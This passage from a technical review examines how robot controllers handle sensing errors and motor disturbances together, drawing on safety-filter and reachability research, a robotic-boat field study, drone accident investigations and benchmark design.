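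Kolathaya and Ames were responding to failures in earlier work with barrier functions, where small sensing errors had caused vehicles to leave narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and actuation had led to collisions between flying robots. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no method for calculating its size.

### One filter for both errors

Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, cover both errors when each has a known limit. They design the filter together with the estimator, or *observer*, because a good observer and a safe controller may be unsafe in combination, even without disturbances. In one of their simulations of this disturbance-free case, an ordinary filter let a simple machine cross a position limit because the filter relied on an estimate that had not yet converged.

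They offer two designs. One uses an observer whose error has a known limit M(t), which shrinks over time to a level set by the disturbances. The filter keeps the estimate far enough inside the safe set that an error of M(t) cannot put the true state outside. The disturbances do not appear separately in this filter's rule because M(t) already includes their effect. No extra margin is needed if the estimation error vanishes faster than the rule lets the robot approach the edge of the safe set, but lasting disturbances keep the error from vanishing.

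The other design needs only a set that contains the true state at every moment. The filter then searches for a command that satisfies the rule, with a margin for the disturbance, at every state in the set. For the robot at the wall, the set contains every value within 0.2 metres of the reading, and the lowest value gives the override derived earlier.

Agrawal and Panagou simulated this second design on a drone moving in a vertical plane. Disturbances accelerated the drone by up to 2 metres per second squared, its position readings were off by up to 5 centimetres, and its tilt readings were off by up to 5 degrees. The drone entered a circular obstacle with the ordinary filter but steered around it with the new one.

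They also flew a Crazyflie, the palm-sized drone from the previous section. Its policy commanded a figure of eight that passed through a physical barrier. With the ordinary filter, the drone slowed as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it, while the filter for both errors kept it clear.

This is evidence that the margins matter, but the flight did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Agrawal and Panagou assumed that the true state lay within the 99.8% confidence interval of a Kalman filter, whereas the theorem requires a set that always contains it. If the filter ran 100 times a second and its misses were independent, the true state would fall outside the interval once every five seconds on average. A Kalman filter's interval can also be far too narrow when an error is a constant bias, as the previous section showed. They estimated the disturbances from hovering flight,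 which may not reveal those that occur in faster flight. The position measurements came from an external motion-capture system, which few drones have outdoors.

### Motors with limited strength

The formula behind the Crazyflie's filter also assumes that the motors can deliver any command. When motors are limited, the only safe command may exceed what they can deliver. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so a filter that first intervenes 5 metres from a wall acts too late.

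With a *backup* barrier function, the filter deals with this by simulating what would happen if a simple backup controller, such as full braking, took over at once. It permits a command only if the backup controller could still bring the robot safely to a small set of states and keep it there indefinitely.

Sensing errors complicate this forecast because the simulation starts from an estimate instead of the true state, and the backup controller would itself act on estimates. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) surrounded the simulated path with an envelope of all the states the robot might occupy, and required the entire envelope to be safe. They proved that a safe command within the motors' limits then always exists, and tested the method in numerical simulations.

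They deliberately left out disturbances to the motion. Their related papers include disturbances and motor limits but assume that the controller knows the true state. Agrawal and Panagou include both errors, but their ready-made filter applies only to motors without limits. An ordinary drone has noisy sensors, disturbed motors and limited thrust, and none of these results covers all three.

### Calculating everywhere the robot could go

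A barrier function changes the robot's commands. *Reachability analysis* leaves the controller alone and calculates every state that the robot could reach with it. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, do this for neural network controllers with limited errors in both the measurements and the motion. Starting from a set of possible states, each time step has three parts:

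- add the largest measurement errors, to find all the observations that the network might receive
- bound the commands that the network could return for them
- apply those commands to the possible states, add the largest disturbances, and enclose the results in a new set

An exact calculation is impractical because a network contains many nonlinear functions. The method encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the observation, so the calculated set is larger than the true one. If the calculated set never touches an obstacle, the robot is safe over the period examined. Otherwise, the robot may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose.

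These bounds tend to widen over time because each step starts with the excess from the step before. The hovering drone shows how much the bounds depend on the method of analysis. Suppose it starts within 1 metre of its mark and corrects half of its measured displacement at each step (k = 0.5). Its readings are off by at most 0.2 metres, and disturbances move it by at most 0.1 metres per step. An analysis that tracks the link between position and command multiplies the old distance limit by 0.5 and adds 0.5·0.2 + 0.1. A cruder analysis calculates the range of possible commands, then allows any of them at any position, including commands that push a displaced drone further away. It multiplies the old limit by 1.5 and adds the same amount.

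| Step | Distance limit, link kept | Distance limit, link ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.70 m | 1.70 m |
| 2 | 0.55 m | 2.75 m |
| 5 | 0.42 m | 10.2 m |
| 10 | 0.40 m | 80.3 m |

Both columns describe the same drone. Its true limit settles at 0.4 metres, with each error contributing 0.2 metres, and the method adds the other 80 metres. With a neural network, the analysis preserves the link only approximately, so its bounds usually fall between these extremes.

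Everett and colleagues measured computing time on a machine with two states, position and velocity, controlled by a network that imitated a conventional controller. Their method took 0.263 seconds after splitting the starting set into 16 parts. The best earlier method took 42.57 seconds and overestimated the reachable sets about six times as much. Splitting the starting set for the earlier method as well gave the tightest bounds, but took 670 seconds. This comparison contained no noise, so it measures the time needed to analyse the network, not the time added by accounting for the two errors. They also applied their method to a six-state drone model with several sources of noise.

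Larger problems remain difficult. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyses one second of flight for a six-state drone whose network has two inner layers of 32 units (about 1,300 weights). In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), the calculated sets sometimes grew so fast that the software crashed. Time steps of 0.01 seconds prevented this, but some calculations then took more than eight hours. The software also could not handle the drone's full equations of motion. The pretrained models in an earlier section are far larger than these networks.

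Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, calculates for each state whether an opponent who chooses the errors within their limits could force the robot into danger. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) sets up this calculation with both perception errors and disturbances at their worst. The traditional method uses a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a machine with two variables needs 10,000 grid points, and a drone with six needs a trillion.

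### How wrong can a camera be?

All these guarantees assume a limit on the sensing error. An engineer might find that limit on the data sheet for a distance sensor, but not for a camera, because the error arises in the network that turns an image into a position and depends on what the image shows.

If the filter assumes an error of at most 0.2 metres but the true error is 0.5 metres, the robot can end up 0.3 metres inside the wall. Each centimetre of error beyond the assumed limit can add a centimetre of intrusion, and the filter's calculations do not reveal the problem.

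Dean and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Machine learning usually measures average error, whereas a safety proof needs a limit at every state. They work with a simplified model of the error:

error ≤ L·γ + σ/√n

Here n is the number of training images taken within a distance γ of the robot's current state, σ reflects the noise in the training labels, and L reflects how much the answer can vary over the distance γ. Suppose L is 0.5, γ is 0.2 metres and σ is 0.4 metres. The limit is then 0.2 metres with 16 training images nearby and 0.5 metres with one. If there are none, there is no limit. A designer can use the formula to decide where to collect images, but L and σ are hard to know for a real camera and network.

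In the second Segway simulation, a system trained on 800 images estimated position and pitch from a virtual camera. The robust filter, which assumed errors of at most 0.2, kept the Segway safe, but the ordinary filter did not. The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit. The excess did no harm here, but it shows that the error can exceed a chosen limit even in a simulation with a fixed camera and controlled lighting.

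Reachability analysis also needs a model of the camera to determine which images each state could produce. One approach uses the geometry of the scene to calculate how the image changes with the robot's position. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), this works in orderly settings such as runways and marked lanes but works poorly elsewhere. Another approach trains a network to generate the images. Such networks often take extra random inputs that account for variation in the images. These inputs have no physical meaning, so analysts give them wide ranges to be safe. The analysis must then cover many images that the camera would never produce, which makes the reachable sets grow very large.

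*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps such random inputs but splits the starting states into cells and simulates many runs from each, looking for a collision. It calculates rigorous bounds only for the cells that remain unresolved. A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply if glare or dirt alters the real camera's images in ways the generator never reproduces.

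### Conformal bounds and changing conditions

*Conformal prediction* replaces the missing limit with a measured one that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer compares the camera's estimates with accurate measurements in 99 independent trials and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th, because it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The engineer needs no knowledge of the network or the shape of the error distribution.

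A safety filter can then use the 95th smallest error as its sensing limit, but the 95% probability applies to a single estimate. A run of 200 estimates would contain about ten errors above the limit on average. The engineer can instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and use the 95th smallest of those, which gives a 95% chance that the limit holds throughout a new run. Raising that chance to 99.9% requires at least 999 runs.

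The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the new trial could have been any of the old ones. Changing conditions break this assumption, as *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) notes, so errors measured on clear days provide no guarantee in fog. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how much the guarantee weakens, using *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distribution of errors shifts by a distance of 0.1, a 95% guarantee falls to 85% at worst. A change in the robot's surroundings that leaves the errors unchanged, such as starting further from the obstacles, barely weakens the guarantee. But the engineer has to know the size of the shift to apply this bound, and that size is unknown when a robot has just entered fog.

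Several variants try to restore the guarantee. One gives more weight to calibration trials that resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing how the conditions have changed. Another adjusts the limit as the robot runs, widening it after each miss. This handles unknown changes, but the robot must find out afterwards how wrong each estimate was, and the method guarantees only the long-run frequency of misses.

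A robot's movements determine what its camera faces, so conditions can change even in constant weather. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) addresses this problem for robots that predict the movements of others around them. A new policy leads the robot to different states, so errors recorded under the old policy are no longer representative. The method divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate error limit for each, with an allowance for the shift that remains. It assumes that the errors at each state keep the same distribution and that only the mix of states changes.

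Actuation disturbances can cause the same shift. Suppose that a camera is accurate to 0.1 metres at a distance but only to 0.4 metres close to a wall, and that nearly all the calibration runs stayed at a distance. The engineer sets the sensing limit at 0.1 metres. A gust or a weak motor then pushes the robot close to the wall, where the limit is wrong. If the filter also allows for a motor error of 0.1 metres per second, and both errors take their worst values, the robot ends up 0.3 metres inside the wall. Calibrating the camera with the motor errors present would include more of these close approaches, though a limit for each region would still be necessary if they remained rare. (Statistical tests of the whole robot, which need no model of its parts, appear in *How should combined robustness be tested?*)

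## What has happened on real vehicles?

In a 2026 trial on a robotic boat, mild errors in sensing, thrust and loading did about as much harm combined as the sum of their separate effects, while strong errors combined did more harm than the sum of theirs. In two of the accident reports below, a single sensing fault led the autopilot to switch off position control or the motors, although no motor had failed.

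### Fourteen conditions on the water

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a policy to steer a 36-kilogram catamaran over floating bottles so that a net between its hulls can catch them. The policy is a small neural network trained with PPO in about ten minutes of simulation, and it ran on the boat without further training. It receives the distance and direction of the target, the boat's speeds and its own previous commands, and returns a command for the thruster on each hull.

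The training simulator included mild versions of both kinds of error. It varied position readings by up to 3 centimetres and thruster strength by up to 10%, and added random errors to the commands (the domain randomisation described earlier).

A repeatable field test needs the same sensing errors every time, which a camera over sunlit water cannot supply. Batista and colleagues therefore bypassed the camera's detections and calculated their own:

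- A program places an imaginary bottle at a chosen point on the water.
- A calibrated model of the camera gives the pixel where that bottle would appear.
- The program shifts the pixel at random within a chosen radius.
- The camera model converts the shifted pixel back into a position on the water, from which the policy receives a distance and a direction.

The tests on the real boat used the same targets and kinds of error as those in a second simulator, whose physics engine differs from the one used in training. Each of the 14 conditions had 15 targets, placed 3, 6 and 9 metres away in five directions, for a total of 210 simulated runs and 210 matching field runs. A run succeeded if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach.

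The table gives the field results. *Excess rotation* is the boat's total turning beyond what it needed to face the target. *Effort* is the sum of the thruster commands divided by the starting distance.

| Condition | Success rate | Excess rotation (radians) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added error | 1.00 | 0.18 | 32.9 |
| Localisation 100 milliseconds late | 1.00 | 0.21 | 32.9 |
| Rate limit missing from training | 0.73 | 2.15 | 64.4 |
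| Late localisation and missing rate limit | 0.60 | 2.06 | 64.0 |
| Right thruster's command cut by 10% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 34.8 |
| Right thruster's command cut by 30% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 40.2 |
| Right thruster's command cut by 50% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 53.1 |
| Payload 10 centimetres right of centre | 1.00 | 0.28 | 41.0 |
| Payload 20 centimetres right of centre | 1.00 | 0.25 | 42.1 |
| Image noise of 5 pixels | 1.00 | 0.20 | 34.0 |
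| Image noise of 25 pixels | 1.00 | 0.29 | 35.1 |
| Image noise of 50 pixels | 1.00 | 0.36 | 33.6 |
| Moderate combination | 1.00 | 0.33 | 45.6 |
| Strong combination | 1.00 | 0.63 | 54.9 |

The moderate combination is the 10% thrust cut, the 10-centimetre payload offset and 5 pixels of noise. The strong one is the 30% cut, the 20-centimetre offset and 50 pixels of noise. The payload weighs 5.2 kilograms, about a seventh of the boat's mass.

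Most of the errors made the boat use more effort but didn't stop it from reaching its targets. With the right thruster's command cut by 30%, the boat still reached every target but needed 22% more effort. With a 50% cut, it missed one target on the first pass and reached it on a second approach. The boat runs its right thruster in reverse to turn sharply right, and the halved command left only 1 newton of reverse thrust. The policy held that thruster at full reverse, but the boat still passed too far from the target.

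### A rate limit missing from training

The worst results came from an error in the simulator. A proprietary microcontroller sits between the boat's computer and its motors. Batista and colleagues measured its output and found that it limits how fast a command can change, so going from full reverse to full ahead takes up to 2 seconds. They trained one policy in a simulator with this limit and another in a simulator without it.

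The limiter was active in every field run, so the slow thrusters themselves did not cause the misses. The policy trained with slow thrusters missed only one target on the first pass in its 180 field runs. The other policy kept turning too far and then correcting, which doubled the effort and reduced its success rate to 0.73.

Delaying the localisation by 100 milliseconds did not change the first policy's success rate but lowered the second's from 0.73 to 0.60. With 15 runs per condition, that is a drop from 11 successes to 9, which chance could easily produce (see *How should combined robustness be tested?*). The drop was larger in simulation, from 14 successes to 10.

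If the delay did cause extra failures, the 15-centimetre limit may explain why only one policy did worse. Without added errors, the first policy passed an average of 4 centimetres from the target in the field, so a slightly larger miss still counted as a success. The second policy missed by an average of 12 centimetres without added errors and 15 with the delay, so a few centimetres could decide whether a run succeeded. The delay did not make the boat swing about more. Excess rotation was 2.15 radians without the delay and 2.06 with it.

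Batista and colleagues conclude that an accurate model of the actuators matters more for this task than realistic noise in the target detections. The error sizes they chose favour this ranking. At the boat's working speed of about 0.5 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds misplaces it by 5 centimetres, whereas the rate limiter can delay a full reversal of thrust by 2 seconds.

Image noise also does unusually little harm in this task. The program redraws the noise twice a second, so successive errors partly cancel, and the errors also shrink as the boat approaches the bottle. In the field data, detections were off by up to 10 pixels and the boat's pitch varied by up to 2 degrees. Errors of this size misplace a bottle by about a metre at a range of 6 metres, but by less than 10 centimetres within 2 metres, where accuracy matters most. A drone that holds its position by satellite does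 not have this advantage. Batista and colleagues warn against generalising their order of priorities to other tasks.

### Additive when mild, worse when strong

The combined conditions let us calculate the interaction directly. The next table shows how much excess rotation increased, in radians, compared with the runs without added errors.

| Error | Increase in the field | Increase in simulation |
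|---|---|---|
| Thrust cut of 30% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Payload 20 centimetres off centre | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Image noise of 50 pixels | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the three | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| All three together, measured | 0.45 | 0.83 |

Under the strong combination, the interaction in excess rotation is 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) in the field and 0.41 radians in simulation. Under the moderate combination, it is close to zero. Excess rotation rose by 0.15 radians in the field, compared with 0.16 for the sum of the separate increases, and by 0.12 in simulation, compared with 0.09. Effort follows the same pattern. In the field, the strong combination raised it by 22.0, compared with 17.2 for the sum of the separate increases, and the moderate combination raised it by 12.7, compared with 11.2.

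This is the expected effect of saturation and rate limits, which make errors interact only when commands are too large or change too quickly for the thrusters.

However, the figures do not isolate the interaction between observation noise and actuation disturbance, because they also include the effect of the payload, which changes the boat itself. Reduced thrust on the right hull makes the boat veer right, and so does a load on the right. The policy must offset both with the difference between its two thrusters, which leaves less of that difference for steering. This could account for much of the interaction even without image noise. Batista and colleagues could have settled the question by testing the errors in pairs, but they did not.

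Two errors together can also cause more excess rotation than the sum of what each causes alone, even when their effects on the boat's motion simply add. Suppose the boat is turning right by 1 degree per step, and each error alternately turns it a further 0.8 degrees right and 0.8 degrees left. With one error, the boat turns right by 1.8 degrees and then by 0.2, so its total turning is unchanged and the excess is zero. With both errors swinging in time with each other, it turns right by 2.6 degrees and then left by 0.6, which is an average of 1.6 degrees per step instead of 1, counting turns in both directions.

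Chance may also have contributed to the field result, since each average covers only 15 runs. The boat showed slightly less excess rotation with the payload 20 centimetres off centre than with it 10 centimetres off, which suggests the averages are uncertain by at least a few hundredths of a radian. The interaction of 0.15 is larger than that, and it has the same direction in the simulation.

A smaller doubt is that the paper gives the middle thrust cut as 30% in its list of conditions but 20% in its table of results. The effort figures fit 30% better. In the field, cuts of 10%, the disputed amount and 50% raised effort by 1.9, 7.3 and 20.2. If the middle cut is 30%, the added effort per percentage point rises steadily from 0.19 to 0.27 to 0.65. If it is 20%, the added effort per point jumps from 0.19 to 0.54 and then falls to 0.43, which is less plausible.

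The label affects the interaction only if the single and combined runs used different cuts, and even then it could not explain the result. Replacing the disputed cut with the 50% one raises the sums only to 0.39 in the field and 0.52 in simulation, still below the measured 0.45 and 0.83.

The second simulator predicted the effects of most single errors fairly well, but it erred in both directions under the hardest conditions. It predicted 14 successes for the policy trained without the rate limit, which succeeded 11 times on the water. It also overestimated the interaction in the strong combination by a factor of almost three.

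### Real bottles and a real camera

Batista and colleagues then switched the real camera back on. Over five missions they scattered 40 plastic bottles, and the boat collected 35 on its own. An operator steered it to the other five, which had drifted out of the search area. Wind and current could push the boat at up to 0.29 metres per second with its thrusters off, more than half its working speed.

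The camera's detections reached the policy about 250 milliseconds after each image, mostly because removing glare took time. This delay did little harm because each image had a timestamp, so the computer could work out where the boat had been when the image was taken and calculate the bottle's position on the water. It then recalculated the distance and direction to the bottle from the boat's latest position. The method assumes that the bottle stays roughly still and that the boat's position is known. The boat's satellite receiver measured that position to within 2 centimetres.

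Sensing errors did affect the program that chooses which bottle to pursue. In trials with calculated detections, the boat's pitching sometimes shifted a bottle's apparent position into the area where the program accepts new targets. The boat then turned towards it briefly before resuming its search. The program also kept no lasting memory of bottles that had left the camera's view. An error that the steering policy tolerated could still send the boat the wrong way, because a small change in a reading can change which target the program chooses.

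### A racing drone and its measured errors

The serious mistake on the boat was that the simulator modelled an actuator incorrectly. An earlier paper, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), presented Swift, a drone that estimates its speed and position from onboard sensors and races at the limit of what its motors can do. At such speeds, a simulator misjudges both the airflow around the drone and the errors in its perception. The project reduced these simulator mistakes by learning them from flight data.

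Kaufmann and colleagues recorded real flights and fitted *residual models* to them. A residual is the real value minus the simulator's prediction. For example, if the simulator predicts an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared in a fast turn and the real drone reaches only 27, the residual is −3. The model learns to predict the residual for similar turns, and the simulator adds it as a correction. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected both the drone's simulated motion and its simulated perception, then trained the policy in the corrected simulator.

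Residual models can make the simulated errors depend on the manoeuvre, which domain randomisation usually does not do. If a sharp turn both blurs the image and makes the drone lose more thrust than predicted, the simulator can reproduce both errors in the same turn, whereas independent random draws would combine them only by chance.

The races took place in June 2022 in an aircraft hangar near Zurich, on a course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races against professional pilots, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. NEDO, a Japanese research agency, reports that Swift's best lap was half a second faster than the best human lap. These results show that a policy trained on measured errors of both kinds can work at very high speed, but not how much each correction contributed.

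The corrections also apply only to conditions like those in the recordings, a weakness they share with the calibrated error limits in the previous section. NEDO adds that the human pilots adapted better, and that Swift could not cope with conditions unlike its training, such as very bright light in the hall. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary by Guido de Croon, who wrote that winning in any environment would also require coping with wind, changing light and less distinct gates.

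### Images with the wrong time

NASA's small Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, ran into trouble in flight in May 2021 because of a fault in the timing of its camera images. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes what happened.

Ingenuity tracked its motion by adding up measurements of acceleration and rotation. Small errors build up in such a sum, so the software corrected it using images from a ground-facing camera, which took 30 a second. For each image, the software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples in the sand should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the image. It used any difference to correct the helicopter's estimated position, velocity and tilt. The controller used these estimates to adjust the rotors 500 times a second.

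About 54 seconds into the sixth flight, one image was lost, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software then compared each image with a prediction for a different moment and adjusted estimates that had been right. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, and there were large control inputs and surges in power use.

A small timing error can cause false corrections. An error of one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, would make the ground appear 13 centimetres out of place at the helicopter's speed of 4 metres per second. This offset would stay constant in steady flight, but it would change whenever the helicopter tilted or changed speed, and the software would treat that change as real motion. The controller would respond, and its response would cause the next false correction.

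The boat's camera detections were a quarter of a second late, but the delay did little harm because the boat's computer had the correct age for each image, whereas Ingenuity's computer had the wrong age for every image.

Two design decisions saved the helicopter. Its engineers had given the control loop a larger stability margin than earlier flights had needed, including a margin for timing errors. They had also programmed the software to ignore the camera during the last part of each descent, so that no sudden correction would disturb the landing. Without the images, the estimate drifted slowly, but for those few seconds this was safer than regular false corrections, and the oscillation died away. Ingenuity landed about 5 metres from its target.

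Only observation noise disturbed this flight. NASA credits the rotors, actuators and power system with meeting the extra demands, and mentions no fault in any of them. The flight supports the need for a stability margin against sensing delays, but it doesn't show how a vehicle copes with observation noise and actuation disturbances together. With a weak motor, the same oscillation might have caused a crash, because the flight used much of what the motors could deliver.

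### Adrift in the wind

On 13 December 2019, a six-rotor survey drone weighing 12.8 kilograms drifted away from a construction site at Wallsend in northern England and hit the roof of a house. *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reconstructs the flight from its log. The drone was climbing on an automatic route in a wind of about 13 knots (6.7 metres per second) when its controller displayed an error.

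The drone calculated its heading separately from its satellite receivers and its magnetic compass. When interference affected the compass and the two headings no longer matched, the autopilot switched to a mode that keeps the drone level and at a constant height but does not hold its position. The drone then drifted at the speed of the wind.

The pilot pressed the return-to-home button several times, but that function needs the same position control that the autopilot had just switched off. Within about ten seconds the drone had drifted about 70 metres and was behind a line of trees. It struck the house 75 seconds after the error appeared. The radio link worked throughout, and the drone would have responded to the joysticks, but nobody moved them. The garden below was empty, but the drone's fall from the roof could have killed someone there.

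This chain of events begins with observation noise and ends with an external force. The AAIB reports no motor fault, so it was not a joint perturbation in the sense used here. But the noise and the force did interact, because the autopilot responded to the noise by no longer correcting position errors, which had been its defence against the force. In the hovering example, this corresponds to setting the gain on position to zero.

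The drone's automatic response relied on a pilot to counter the wind, which was reasonable if the pilot was ready to act but dangerous otherwise. Some weeks earlier, the same drone had lost its satellite position and entered the same mode, but the pilot already had his hands on the joysticks and landed it safely. The AAIB therefore recommended that operators practise manual flying.

A drone can also drift away with no sensing error. The *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* from CHIRP, a British safety reporting programme, describes a police drone flying over Poole on two batteries. One disconnected shortly after take-off, and the autopilot restricted the drone's top speed. The wind at 400 feet then rose above that speed. The drone drifted out of sight, lost contact with its operator, and hit the wall of a house during an automatic low-battery landing.

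This incident combined reduced actuation with an external force, the wind. A drone cannot hold its position in a wind faster than its top speed, whatever its controller gain. The wind also exceeded the manufacturer's limit, so the drone might have drifted even with both batteries connected.

### Motors that stopped in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at a test range in Oregon. Both were returning to land when their software cut power to all six propellers. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, states that they fell from 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 metres).

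Each drone measured its height with a lidar, which times light reflected from the ground. According to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents reviewed by Bloomberg, false lidar readings made the software register a landing and shut down the motors. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of an NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to the loss of power.

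The accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more sensitive to it. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause does not mention rain either. The accounts agree on the sequence of a software update, a false altitude and a shutdown, but what triggered the false readings remains uncertain.

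The failure came entirely from observation noise. The motors delivered no thrust because the software commanded none, so there was no actuation disturbance. Testers could have exposed the problem by feeding false heights to a drone in flight, but not by weakening its motors.

One false reading could do so much harm because a landing detector works as a switch. Over most of the range, a change in measured height alters the thrust only slightly, but at the landing threshold a small further change cuts the thrust from enough to fly to zero. In the earlier bound on false readings, the gain L is extremely high at this threshold, so the guaranteed tolerance is almost zero. There was also no time to recover, since a fall from 66 metres takes about four seconds.

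Amazon's previous model had two switches on its underside that closed on contact with the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, its software confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so two open switches would have overridden a false lidar reading. The MK30 has no such switches. Amazon called the report misleading and disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes. It said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone now uses several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

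Two drones with the same lidar and software failed in the same way within minutes, so two such lidars on one drone might well have failed together. A contact switch would probably be a better backup than a second lidar because it works on a different principle and is unlikely to share the fault.

In an earlier accident, a false reading was followed by a real loss of thrust. In October 2018, a DJI Matrice 210 was hovering 260 feet above central Manchester, with just over 12 minutes of flying time on its display, when it suddenly dropped and slewed sideways to the ground. Another AAIB investigation found that one of its batteries had reported too high a charge. The false reading hid the battery's weakness, so the drone stayed in the air until its motors lost power. Of the five accidents, only this one combined observation noise with a loss of power to the motors, and both came from the same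 battery.

### The flights that leave no report

Four of these five accidents involved a false reading, but this does not show that sensing errors are more dangerous than actuation disturbances. Investigations usually follow damage, and no one writes a report about a drone that flew home safely with a poor compass and a worn propeller. The record therefore omits most cases in which both problems occurred and the controller compensated for them.

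The Wallsend report is a rare record of a failure that ended in a safe landing. The drone lost satellite position, and the report mentions this only because a crash followed a few weeks later. Even damage does not always lead to a full investigation. FLYING describes an MK30 that clipped an internet cable in Texas in November 2025 and damaged its propellers. Amazon reported the incident and the aviation regulator opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

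Estimating a crash rate from accident counts also requires the number of flights. According to FLYING, Amazon's drones passed 100 deliveries in 2023, and the company had published no newer total by the time of the Texas incident.

Comparing sensing and motor errors also requires knowing how often each occurs. Suppose that 1,000 flights have a compass fault and 10 have a motor fault, and that five of each crash. The accident record would include five crashes for each fault, although a flight with a motor fault is 100 times as likely to crash. Combined faults are even harder to assess, because an investigator who has found a failed compass has little reason to measure whether one motor was also 5% weak.

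Logs seldom contain the true size of an error, so investigators must infer it. The AAIB never identified the source of the interference at Wallsend. In October 2025, two MK30s struck the same crane in Arizona. The preliminary reports that FLYING describes give the first drone's last broadcast altitude as about 200 feet, while the crane's operator estimated that the impacts occurred at 150 to 165 feet. The difference could come from a wrong altitude reading, a descent after the last broadcast or a poor estimate by eye. These figures alone do not show whether a sensing error or a motor error played any part.

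## How should combined robustness be tested?

To measure how two errors combine, a tester has to run the robot without added errors, with each error alone, and with both together. Starting positions should match across all four conditions, and each error should take the same values alone and in combination. Few published tests meet this standard, and many use too few runs to detect an interaction.

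### Choosing the errors and the score

The forms and sizes of the test errors should be measured on working robots. An engineer can compare a position sensor's readings with a more accurate reference, such as a motion-capture system, and a motor's commanded speed with its measured speed. Whole recordings are more useful than the largest errors alone because they also show how long each error lasts and whether sensor and motor errors occur together.

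In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) scale motor errors by their physical effect. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, tests six pretrained robot models on LIBERO's simulated arm tasks. Its actuation errors combine wrong strength, bias, misalignment, lag and random error. Sawada and Kasahara chose the three severity levels so that an arm replaying fixed commands strays about 10, 20 or 40 millimetres from its path. An engineer can compare these distances with the error of a real arm, though they do not come from robots in service.

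The undisturbed run is the baseline for measuring every loss of performance, but its success rate is a poor predictor of which policy is more robust. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the model AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT without errors (95% against 94%) but less often with them (50% against 58%).

The score can also mislead. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found that SAC scored better than its rivals under some strong disturbances because it failed sooner and the score covered only the steps before the failure. Testers should therefore count failures separately from the average score.

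### Measuring the interaction

With the four conditions complete, the interaction is

loss under both errors − loss under observation noise alone − loss under actuation disturbance alone

A positive interaction means that the errors together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. But the interaction can be negative even when some runs fail only under both errors, because success rates don't record which runs fail. Suppose a robot succeeds from every starting position without errors, from 75% of positions under either error alone, and from 55% under both. The separate losses add up to 50 points and the joint loss is 45, so the interaction is −5 points. If each error alone causes failure from the same quarter of positions, the robot succeeds from the other 75% under either error alone. Since it succeeds from only 55% under both, at least 20% of positions fail only when the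 errors are combined.

Sawada and Kasahara designed their benchmark to reveal such cases. They fixed 400 combinations of task, starting position and error values. Each model attempted all 400 under each of six perturbations (camera position, lighting, starting pose, image corruption, actuation error and reworded instructions), and then under all six at once. They counted two kinds of change:

- *emergent failures*, where the robot succeeds under every perturbation alone but fails under all of them together
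- *compensated successes*, where it fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under all of them together

For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.5% of the combinations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The success rate under all six perturbations therefore differed by only 0.25 percentage points from the share of combinations that succeeded under each one separately, although more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed. For VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity, three quarters of the failures under the joint condition were emergent, so tests of single perturbations would not have revealed them.

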